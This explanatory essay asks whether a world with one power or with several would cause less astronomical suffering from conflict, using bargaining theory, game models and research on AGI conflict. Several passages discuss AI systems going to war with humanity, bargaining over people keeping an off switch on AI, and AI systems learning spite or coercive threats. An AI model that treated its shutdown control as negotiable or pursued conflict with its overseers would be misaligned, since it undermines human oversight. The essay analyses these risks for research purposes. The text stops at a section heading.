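# Unipolar and multipolar futures: would fewer competing powers mean less suffering from conflict?

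## What unipolar and multipolar futures are

A unipolar future is one in which a single actor holds power that no rival can contest. In a multipolar future, several powerful actors coexist and have to deal with one another. Scholars of international relations have long used these terms to classify periods of history by their number of great powers. Writers on the long-term future adopted them, partly because a breakthrough in artificial intelligence might one day give one government, company or machine a lead that nobody else could close. Some of these writers argue that a world with a single power would avoid the worst conflicts between very powerful actors, and the mass suffering those conflicts could cause. Others reply that the transition to a single power may itself start a conflict, that a single power can cause suffering that nobody can stop, and that several powers may be able to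 keep the peace by agreement.

### Counting powers

A power, or pole, is an actor strong enough that no other can coerce it without unacceptable losses. A world with one power is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Writers on AI often call any world with more than one power multipolar. The powers in the historical material are states, but an AI system that nobody could coerce would also be a power.

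Scholars disagree about how powerful a state must be to count as a pole. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, set a high threshold. They define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and that excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed force and the competence of its institutions. They report broad agreement that four or more states met this standard before 1945, two by about 1950, and only the United States by the 1990s. In 2006 the United States had roughly a quarter of the world's economic output and 46 percent of its military spending.

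A Cato Institute essay on the end of the American era argues that a state can be a pole without roughly matching the leading power. Historically, a great power only had to influence the calculations of other leading states in peace and "make a good showing against them in war", and Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles by that standard. Defining a power as an actor that nobody can coerce easily is closer to this looser test.

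The number of poles in the world today depends on the threshold used. The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, reported in 2025 that scholars disagreed about whether the world had one pole, two, many or none. The United States still accounted for almost 40 percent of military spending and China for less than half of the American figure, which suggests a unipolar world. If China only has to be able to sustain a serious competition with the United States to count as a pole, there are two. The public also disagreed in the conference's survey, where majorities in Germany recognised three great powers and majorities in India recognised nine.

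### Hegemons, singletons and the people inside them

Even under the strict definition of unipolarity, the strongest state is far from ruling the world. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro described the system after the Soviet collapse as unipolar but still anarchic, with no authority above the states. Other countries pursued their own policies, and several could deter the United States, meaning they had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He counted Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea among them.

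After 1991 the United States was a hegemon, meaning the strongest of several independent states, but one the others could still resist or fight. Monteiro uses "hegemon" more narrowly, for a state that controls the external behaviour of all the others, so he calls the United States of that period a unipole but not a hegemon. By the looser test of what counts as a power, the nuclear-armed states that Washington could not coerce were also powers, so the world of the 1990s was multipolar, with the United States as its hegemon.

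Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described something much stronger, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The United States of the 1990s was a hegemon but not a singleton, because it could not tax China, redraw Russia's borders or ensure that neither country would grow into a rival. Even a world government would not meet Bostrom's definition if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of Earth.

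Political scientists who write about unipolarity usually mean a hegemon among armed and independent states, while writers on AI who imagine a unipolar outcome often mean something closer to a singleton, an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy. The record of war and peace under American predominance is therefore only limited evidence about a world in which nobody could resist. Part of the case for a singleton is true by definition, since such an agency will not fight a war over supremacy. But we don't know whether any real order would meet the definition, or what would be lost in building one. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

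The number of powers also doesn't determine how many people hold power within each. A powerholder is a person or agent with a real share in deciding the future, and one power may contain one powerholder or millions. Bostrom counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as singletons. He adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He even allows for a singleton without a government, if all advanced cultures came to share fundamentally the same values or if a self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. Five rival dictatorships would be five powers with perhaps five powerholders, far fewer than a single world republic with millions of voters. So an argument against dictatorship is not necessarily an argument against having one power, though the two are easy to confuse.

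### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The suffering at issue in this debate is larger than anything in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks (suffering risks) as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead defines them as risks of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

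Both thresholds are very high. Meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, yet Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count factory farming as a realised s-risk, because the term requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. By that standard, a third world war among humans on Earth would probably not qualify either. The scenarios that do qualify mostly involve space settlement or vast numbers of digital minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all, and if they could not, their numbers would not add to the suffering in these scenarios.

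An s-risk also differs from an extinction risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The event counts as an s-risk even though civilisation flourishes.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, great suffering is a by-product of the efficient means somebody uses to pursue a goal. The agent is indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to make the sacrifices a painless alternative would require. In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or vengeance, or to force an opponent to yield. A natural s-risk can occur without a powerful agent. Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same could be true on many planets.

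Conflict-driven suffering comes from fighting, from threats that someone carries out, and from what actors do to avoid losing to rivals. Most of it is agential. Baumann classifies large-scale war and threats to bring about the worst possible outcome this way, and DiGiovanni does the same for conflict between AI systems with different goals. The AIs in DiGiovanni's case need not want suffering for its own sake. They fail to reach a compromise, at least one of them uses harm as a tactic, and all of them end up worse off than if they had made a deal.

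Measures taken out of fear of rivals can also cause incidental suffering. Baumann mentions an AI system that runs large numbers of simulations to predict what other agents will do. If the simulated minds can suffer, their suffering is a by-product of the forecast, but rivalry may be the reason for making it. An estimate that counted only deliberate harm would miss this suffering. Natural s-risks are the only type that conflict does not explain.

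### The claim, and the sum it belongs to

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk briefly states the case for one power. It examines how cooperation might fail among actors who have AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas, in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated but each has a reason not to. Clifton writes that, for reducing these failures, a transition that ends in a unipolar outcome is "prima facie" preferable to one that ends with power distributed. The greater the chance of a single dominant actor, the lower the chance of conflict, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance".

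Fewer competing powers might mean less suffering because conflict takes at least two parties, and Clifton expects that the losses from a failed bargain could grow massively with the capabilities of those who fail to strike it. But he doubts that the analysis is so simple, because scholars of international relations have disagreed since at least the 1960s over which distribution of power is safest. The agenda leaves open which distributions carry the least risk, how likely each of them is, and whether anyone could push the world towards a safer one without severe side effects such as an arms race.

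Writing out the whole quantity of interest makes it easier to see how much the claim covers:

$$E[S] = T + \sum_i p_i\,(C_i + N_i)$$

*E*[*S*] is expected suffering, the average across all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *T* is the expected suffering from conflict on the way to an end state. Each end state *i* (such as a singleton, a hegemon among weaker states, two powers, or many powers) has a probability *p*, an amount of suffering from conflict within it, *C*, and an amount of suffering that would occur in it without any conflict, *N*.

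Clifton claims only that *C* is lower once one actor dominates. His qualification about achieving dominance excludes *T*, and *N* falls outside the subject of cooperation failure. The claim also does not include values for the probabilities.

Suppose for simplicity that only two end states are possible, unipolar (*u*) and multipolar (*m*). Somebody's efforts shift a probability of δ from the multipolar to the unipolar one and add Δ*T* to the suffering on the way. Those efforts reduce expected suffering only if

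$$\delta\,[(C_m - C_u) + (N_m - N_u)] > \Delta T$$

Suppose conflict causes 10 units of suffering in the multipolar world and none in the unipolar world, other suffering is 5 units in both, and the efforts raise the probability of the unipolar world by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is then 1 unit. If the struggle to get there adds more than 1 unit of suffering, the efforts have made things worse, even though Clifton's claim is true in this example. Now suppose other suffering in the unipolar world is 15 units instead. Both worlds then contain 15 units in total, so ending conflict gains nothing, even before counting the suffering caused by the transition.

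Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so the inequality only shows which facts one would need. The difference between a hegemon and a singleton also matters here, because a hegemon can still fight, so its *C* may not be zero.

The advantages and dangers Bostrom lists affect all the terms. One advantage, an end to arms races that could lead to enormous destruction, would lower *C*. The danger that a singleton turns out bad, and a whole civilisation with it, belongs mainly under *N*. An attempt to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant powers, would raise *T*. He notes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky, so Δ*T* might sometimes be negative.

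### Who has a stake in the answer

The sum counts only suffering, so joy doesn't reduce it, and an end state in which nobody survives adds nothing to it. This is less of a defect than it sounds for people with suffering-focused views. DiGiovanni describes a range of these views. Some accept an act that increases suffering only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. On the strictest, no amount of good can justify a net increase in the most intense suffering. Someone who holds the strictest view can compare unipolar and multipolar futures by the sum alone, and one of their main worries will be powerful actors who might create suffering as a bargaining tactic.

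Classical utilitarians, as Sotala and Gloor describe them, may consider 10^20 happy lives exactly as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. They might therefore accept astronomical suffering if it made even more happiness possible, though they would want above all to avoid a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all of time. Prioritarians give more weight to helping those who are worse off, so they lean towards preventing the worst lives first. Defenders of rights can object that a mind in enormous suffering with no way out has lost any meaningful autonomy.

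The Center for Reducing Suffering calls the avoidance of astronomical suffering a common denominator of almost all plausible value systems. That seems right, but these value systems agree only when all else is equal. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, weighs astronomical suffering alongside extinction and the loss of positive value, partly because measures against one of these risks may increase another. The likelihood of astronomical suffering also matters. DiGiovanni grants that there is no direct evidence for risks of such suffering (s-risks) and that most intelligent agents have an incentive to use their resources for something other than suffering. A utilitarian who expects the future to be very good can accept both points and still prioritize preventing extinction.

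Even that utilitarian has a reason to care about conflict. When bargaining fails, every party ends up worse off than it would have been under some agreement they could have reached. A party that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, for example, would end up with fewer of them after a ruinous war.

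## Why rational powers sometimes fight

It is strange that capable parties ever fail to strike a bargain if failure leaves all of them worse off. Some wars have simple explanations. Leaders can overrate their armies out of patriotic fervour, or take the spoils while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set such cases aside and asked how two states could end up at war even if each acted as a single, clear-headed agent that weighed everything it stood to lose. The same question applies to very powerful future actors. Greater intelligence might remove patriotic fervour, but it is less clear that it would remove the causes Fearon found.

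### The bargaining range

Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. They can divide it in any proportion, or they can fight a war in which the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs each side *c*, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. A prefers a peaceful share *x* if *x* is larger than *p* − *c*. B keeps 1 − *x* and prefers peace if that is larger than 1 − *p* − *c*, or in other words if *x* is smaller than *p* + *c*. Both sides do better than war with any division in which

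$$p - c < x < p + c$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both better off than war. The width of the range, 2*c*, equals the total amount the war would destroy, which is 0.2 here.

A stronger A gets better terms, but strength alone gives it no reason to fight, and neither does dissatisfaction. If A holds only 0.3 of the territory today, it would rather fight than leave things as they are, but B would rather hand over another 0.25 than face that war. Fearon used this result against two popular explanations. One is that wars break out when both sides expect to gain more than they lose, which doesn't explain why they pass up a deal that would give them even more. The other is that nothing prevents war where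 no authority stands above the states, which is true but doesn't explain why they fight when nothing described so far prevents a deal.

Fearon measures the cost *c* relative to the stakes, so a side that cares enormously about winning has a small *c* even if it expects terrible losses. The cost also includes only what matters to the decision-makers, so the suffering of people or digital minds they ignore does not widen the bargaining range.

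Fearon assumed that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share worth the same on average. He doubted that prizes that seem hard to divide, such as thrones and holy places, explain many wars, since states can add payments or link one issue to another. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if nobody can divide the prize, A and B could draw lots for it, with a 60 percent chance for A. On average A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. Even two sides that like to gamble should prefer the lottery, because it offers the same gamble as war without the destruction. But the loser of the draw can still go to war, and may have good reason to. Powell therefore concludes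 that indivisible prizes are a case of the commitment problem, where a deal fails because somebody would later gain by breaking it. In his view, that leaves two broad explanations for war between rational states, private information and commitment problems.

### Private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A doesn't know how much a war would cost B. A tough B, with a cost of 0.1, would accept any deal that gives A up to 0.7, while a reluctant B, with a cost of 0.3, would accept up to 0.9. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

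A can safely ask for 0.7, which B will accept whether it is reluctant or tough. If A asks for 0.9, a reluctant B will accept, but a tough B will fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is reluctant. Asking for 0.9 is then worth 0.78 on average, so A does so and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. If A had known that B was tough, it would have asked for 0.7 and avoided war. Fearon shows that this happens under very broad conditions. As long as A cannot find out how much war would hurt B, and war would not hurt A too much, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

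B cannot convince A just by saying that it is tough. A reluctant B would say the same, because A would then lower its demand from 0.9 to 0.7, and A knows this. B might convince A by taking a step that a reluctant B would not dare to take, such as mobilising its army, but such a step can start the war it was meant to prevent.

Fearon finds this pattern in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly he supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for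 a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

The two sides can also disagree about who would win. Each may overestimate its own chances, and the range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 1 + 2*c*. With *c* = 0.1, this happens if A puts its chances at 65 percent and B puts its own at 60 percent. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It could not use that knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare for the attack.

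In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this sort of disagreement between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy. He considers AGI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly equals humanity's. The outcome of a war with them would be hard to predict, because an AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on software. Goldstein recognises that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict, so this difficulty alone need not make them disagree. He therefore adds that AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data than people do, and that people who think of AI as a docile tool may see no need to bargain with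 it.

Private information cannot explain every war, though. Powell points out that each side learns a great deal about the other by fighting, so long wars are a puzzle. Of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. If ignorance were the only obstacle, learning more should also have led to a deal before the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy him. It went to war after it had become more confident about what he wanted, because it was unwilling to grant it.

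### Preventive war

Two powers that know everything about each other can still fight if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with probability *p*′. The winner of a war now takes both prizes, so fighting now is worth 2*p* to A if we ignore the costs of war for the moment.

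B can offer A at most the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. It can promise A any share of the second, but when the time comes B could fight and win with probability 1 − *p*′. It will not settle for less than that, so A cannot count on more than *p*′. The best peace that A can believe in is worth 1 + *p*′, and A fights now if

$$2p > 1 + p'$$

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 today and will drop to 0.3. War now is worth 1.6 to A, and the best credible peace is worth 1.3, so A attacks even though B offers the entire first prize. If A's chance will drop only to 0.7, the best credible peace is worth 1.7, and B can find terms that A prefers to war.

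Suppose now that any war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting wastes 0.2 in total. In the case where A's chance drops to 0.3, war now is worth 1.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both would prefer a deal that gives A the whole first prize and 0.55 of the second, since A would get 1.55 and B 0.45. But in the second period B could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave A more than 0.4. A foresees this and expects at most 1.4 from peace. A therefore goes to war, because B cannot commit today to keeping the deal, even though it would like to. Each side's loss from war would have to exceed 0.15 before A preferred to wait.

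Fearon emphasises that A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when B is stronger, not because it fears that B will attack it later. War can start this way even if neither side is greedy, mistaken or suspicious of the other's motives. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Both the size and the speed of the shift in power matter. Powell's general result is that bargaining must break down if power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In his model with infinitely many periods, if war destroys a fifth of all future benefits, very patient states will fight when the chance of winning suddenly shifts by more than 25 percentage points. The same shift spread over many periods need not lead to war, because B can concede enough to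 A in each period to keep A from fighting.

The advantage of striking first is a special case. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings don't help because the one who is shot can't retaliate later. In the bargaining model, no peace is stable if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 2*c*, or 20 percentage points with *c* = 0.1. Powell interprets this as another shift in power, since a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. The governments of 1914 thought it was very large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until July.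 Fearon thinks the advantage mostly narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

A concession can also change the balance of power. The Golan Heights give a military advantage to whoever holds them, so a country that gives them up is weaker in the next negotiation. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any agreement on whether AI systems may improve themselves, or whether people may keep a switch that turns them off. He also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, partly because AI systems can help build better ones. Humanity would then be in A's position, tempted to fight while it still could.

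Powell describes two more ways commitment can fail. First, a faction that expects victory to keep it in office may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better with a deal, because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to compensate it once they are in charge. Second, states may have to arm to keep the peace. If deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it once, war can look like the better choice. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

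### Chicken and the race to commit

Two sides may fight even without private information or commitment problems, because there is more than one way to make peace and they may not choose the same one. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can yield or drive on. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
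| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A is sure that B will drive on, A should yield, and vice versa. So two outcomes are stable, one where only A yields and one where only B yields. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver could gain by changing only their own behaviour. But each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and nothing in the game determines which one they should choose.

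In another equilibrium, both act at random. Let *q* be the probability that B drives on. If A yields, it gets −*q* on average. If it drives on, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, or 1 − 11*q* on average. A will choose at random only if these averages are equal, which requires *q* = 0.1. By the same reasoning, A also drives on 10 percent of the time, so the two crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

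Even if the risk of a crash in a single encounter is only 1 percent, the chance of at least one crash over 100 independent encounters is about 63 percent. Worse crashes make the drivers more careful. If each driver loses 100 in a crash instead of 10, each drives on only 1 percent of the time, and the chance of a crash falls to 1 in 10,000. This is a serious argument for expecting restraint from powers with terrible weapons, but it depends on each side correctly judging how likely the other is to drive on. With the original payoffs, a driver who puts that probability below 10 percent will drive on, so if both drivers put it at 5 percent, they will crash.

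In a commitment race, each side rushes to bind itself to a demand before its rival does. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching, because the other driver can then only yield or crash. Since this works for whoever does it first, both drivers have a reason to hurry, and if they do it at the same moment, neither can prevent the crash.

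Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses the danger for agents he calls consequentialists, who choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Even if a rival has maliciously made itself unable to yield, a consequentialist still yields, because −1 is better than −10. This gives rivals a reason to commit early. A consequentialist can protect itself by committing first, but then it has to act before it knows what its rival has done. If it waits to find out, it may be too late to do anything but yield.

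### Rival standards of fairness and different starting beliefs

Even without a race, two powers may reject each other's terms because they disagree about which deal is fair. Torges calls this the mixed-motive coordination problem in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Many possible deals cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off, and the two sides need to pick the same one.

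In the example with a bargaining range from 0.5 to 0.7, suppose A thinks a fair division should reflect the chances of winning and refuses anything below 0.6. B believes in equal shares and will let A have at most 0.55. Both limits lie within the range, so a deal at either one would leave both sides better off than war. But no division satisfies both, so they fight.

B may have a reason to reject 0.6 even if the alternative is a war. Torges argues that a power may have committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it. An AI system could acquire such a commitment in training, either because it worked well there or because the system copied people who behave that way. People differ in this respect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Torges cites a study of fifteen small-scale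 societies in which average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent, while average offers by students at Western universities were usually between 42 and 48 percent.

Torges's other difficulty is the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win. But this assumes that they started from the same prior, and Torges argues that no rule of rationality picks out one prior as correct. A machine-learning system's prior might depend on the random numbers used to start its training. Two powers could then share all their evidence and still disagree by enough to close the bargaining range. One could also believe the other's bluff or dismiss a genuine warning.

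The two powers could try to solve this by agreeing on a common standard of fairness and a common prior before they negotiate about anything else. But any standard will favour one of them, so they first have to bargain over the standard, and they may disagree about how to do that fairly too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Agreement therefore isn't guaranteed, but it may still be likely, because people sometimes escape the regress by accepting a procedure that seems good enough.

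### A map of the causes

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, combine these explanations in one framework and apply it to AI. In one part of that work, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines a costly conflict as one where all the agents would prefer some other outcome. Rational agents maximise expected utility, which means they choose whatever gives them the best result on average by their own values. Clifton argues informally that the following six causes cover every way such agents can end up in a costly conflict.

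| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A side cannot or will not reveal its strength or resolve | A demands 0.9 from a tough B |
| Inability to commit | A side would later gain by breaking the deal | Preventive war |
| Indivisible prize and no possible lottery | The sides cannot share the prize or draw lots for it | Two princes claim one throne |
| A poor equilibrium | Both sides keep to a stable outcome although another would suit both better | Two hunters each chase a hare because neither expects help with a stag |
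| Miscoordination | The sides aim at different peaceful outcomes | Both drivers expect the other to yield |
| Fear of agents who punish cooperation | A side refuses to cooperate because the other might harm cooperators | An AI system that never cooperates, to avoid such punishment |

The argument that the list of causes is complete relies on a known result about games without private information. If players can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, and can draw lots together, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if such a game has no efficient equilibrium, the players must lack one of those two abilities. Private information is another possible cause of failure. The remaining causes cover cases where a good equilibrium exists but the players don't reach it. Clifton considers the last cause in the table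 implausible and focuses mostly on private information, inability to commit and miscoordination.

The emphasis on miscoordination departs from earlier work on war. Powell regarded coordination failures as at best a weak explanation for why rational players fight, because it is hard to see why they would settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. These doubts seem convincing for the two hunters, who both want the stag and only need to talk. They are less convincing in Chicken, where talking doesn't settle who should yield. Rationality as Clifton defines it also doesn't ensure that each side knows the other's strategy, so two drivers who both act sensibly on mistaken beliefs can still crash.

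All six causes assume that the agents would rather have avoided the conflict, but some agents may not count conflict as a loss at all. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever is worst for its rival. An unforgiving one would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are quite unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely. Suppose A counts every loss to B as half as good as an equal gain of its own. In the example with *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, and the bargaining range shrinks by a third. If both sides valued the other's losses as highly as their own gains, the range would vanish.

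An AI system could become spiteful without anyone designing it to be. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming an opponent, even if doing so also hurts itself. A system that learns from human behaviour might also pick up aggressive habits that those people would not endorse on reflection.

### Would superintelligent agents always find the deal?

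There is a good case for the objection that agents far more intelligent than people would foresee these problems and make a deal. AI systems might be able to prove what human leaders can only assert. Clifton suggests that two of them could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other and have the copies report only what the negotiators need to know. Japan could not reveal its strength in 1904 without giving away its plans, but this procedure might have let it do so. To keep a promise even if the balance of power shifted, the two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If agents can reveal information on condition that the other side commits to an agreement, and can rely on that commitment, an efficient equilibrium always exists.

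Clifton doubts that AI systems would always be able to inspect each other's minds or design trustworthy successors when they needed to. They may be able to start a destructive war long before they can do either. Even if a system could make itself more transparent, the work might take too long while a rival was catching up. Some information may also be too complex to verify. Whether a huge civilisation would fight might depend on so many details that outsiders could only find out by running resource-intensive simulations of it. The problems of early development would fade if AI systems survived long enough to mature, but the problem of complexity might remain.

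Miscoordination is harder to dismiss, because even an agent that can make credible promises may have to commit itself before it knows what others have committed to. Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that intelligence is not enough to prevent it. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. He thinks a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed, because bargaining skill does not determine which of many acceptable deals each side will insist on. The example does not prove this, since the crisis ended without a nuclear war and better bargainers might never have let it go so far.

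Greater ability may make things worse for a while. Clifton warns that an agent whose commitments are more credible may make threats more boldly, and would then carry some of them out. The power to bind oneself would let B promise A a fair share of the second prize, which would avert a preventive war. But it would also make it easier to commit to not backing down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. As a partial safeguard, Clifton mentions that the agents could commit in advance to bargain again if their demands turn out to be incompatible, and once more if that fails too.

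Torges also considers the possibility that most advanced agents will be reasonable enough to work together to find a standard of fairness that each can accept. Such an agent would give up a little in most negotiations to avoid ruin in a few, which seems a good trade for almost any goals. But he sees no guarantee that developers will train their systems to reason this way. A system learns to deal with partners like those it meets in training, where failing to reach agreement usually reduces its rewards. Two systems that learned to bargain together may therefore get along well, but systems that rival developers built separately may have learned ways of bargaining that are each reasonable but incompatible.

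## How the number of powers changes the risk of conflict

A war requires at least two parties, and adding powers increases the number of pairs that could fight. It also changes how each pair behaves, because any two powers have to consider what a third will do.

### Counting pairs

Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair runs a 1 percent risk of war over some period, the same as the chance of a crash in the game of Chicken, and suppose that no war affects the chance of any other. The chance of at least one war is then

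$$1 - 0.99^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

If each pair of powers has an independent 1 percent risk of conflict, two powers have a 1 percent risk overall. Five powers form ten pairs, which raises the risk of at least one conflict to about 10 percent, and ten powers form 45 pairs, which raises it to about 36 percent. A single power has no rival to fight, so the risk is zero.

Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990) used this argument to predict that Europe would become more dangerous after the Cold War. The paper considers seven states before 1914, which form 21 pairs, but names only six seriously hostile relationships among them. It considers twelve states before the Second World War, which form 66 pairs, and lists about thirteen conflicts. Most pairs had little to fight over, so the formula overstates the danger of adding a power that gets on with its neighbours.

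An even bigger problem is that wars are not independent. Mearsheimer points out that the disputes in his lists were connected, so any one of them could set off a general war. *Ties that Bias in International Conflict* describes how alliances draw other states into what began as a contest between two, and how fighting can spread to places nearby.

If each of the ten pairs among five powers has a 1 percent risk of war, the expected number of pairs at war is 0.1, whether or not the wars are connected. If the risks are independent, there is a 9.6 percent chance of at least one war, which will usually involve only two powers. If either all ten pairs fight or none do, the chance of war is only 1 percent, but any war involves all five powers. Real alliances fall somewhere between these two cases.

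A third party may also make a dispute more likely to escalate to war. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) reports that about 2 percent of military disputes between two states escalated to war, compared with 15 percent of disputes involving more than two. This doesn't prove that extra parties cause wars, since the most serious disputes probably attract the most states. But there are also theoretical reasons to expect extra parties to raise the risk of war.

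### Three powers and one prize

Two powers that can divide a prize always have some division that both prefer to war, but three powers may not. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, any two of them are certain to defeat the third, and fighting causes no losses. Each starts with a third of the prize. A and B can seize C's share and hold half each. C now has nothing to lose, so it offers A 0.6 of the prize for help against B and keeps 0.4. B, which now has nothing, can then offer C half the prize to turn on A.

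No division ends this cycle. To be safe from attack, a division would have to leave every pair of powers with nothing to gain, which means that each pair must already hold the whole prize between them:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1$$

Adding these up gives 2(*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub>) ≥ 3. But the shares add up to 1, so the left side is only 2. The core, which is game theorists' term for the set of divisions that no coalition can profitably overturn, is therefore empty.

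Losses from war can restore peace among three powers only if they are large. If two powers lose *k* between them by attacking the third, they gain only if their victim holds more than *k*. An equal split is therefore safe if *k* is at least a third of the prize, but no split is safe if *k* is smaller. For example, if the split is equal and each attacker loses 0.1 of the prize by fighting, together they lose 0.2 and take 0.33, so they still gain. Between two powers, any loss from fighting leaves room for a deal.

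A threatened state may be able to save itself without a war. *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) models systems in which states can give each other resources and the side with more resources wins. Suppose A holds 40 percent of the world's resources, B holds 35 and C holds 25. If A and B threaten to carve up C, C can give A 10 points, which brings A to exactly half. B now has to defend C, because any further gain would let A defeat B and C combined. A cannot beat the two of them yet, so all three states survive, although C is left with only 15 percent. This requires each state to know quite precisely how strong the others are, and a sudden shift in power could upset it.

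The risk of powers ganging up on another may be worst when there are exactly three. Mearsheimer notes that when two of three attack the other, the victim has no possible ally left. A fourth power could side with the victim and make it two against two, so adding a power might make an attack less tempting.

### Disputes over a policy

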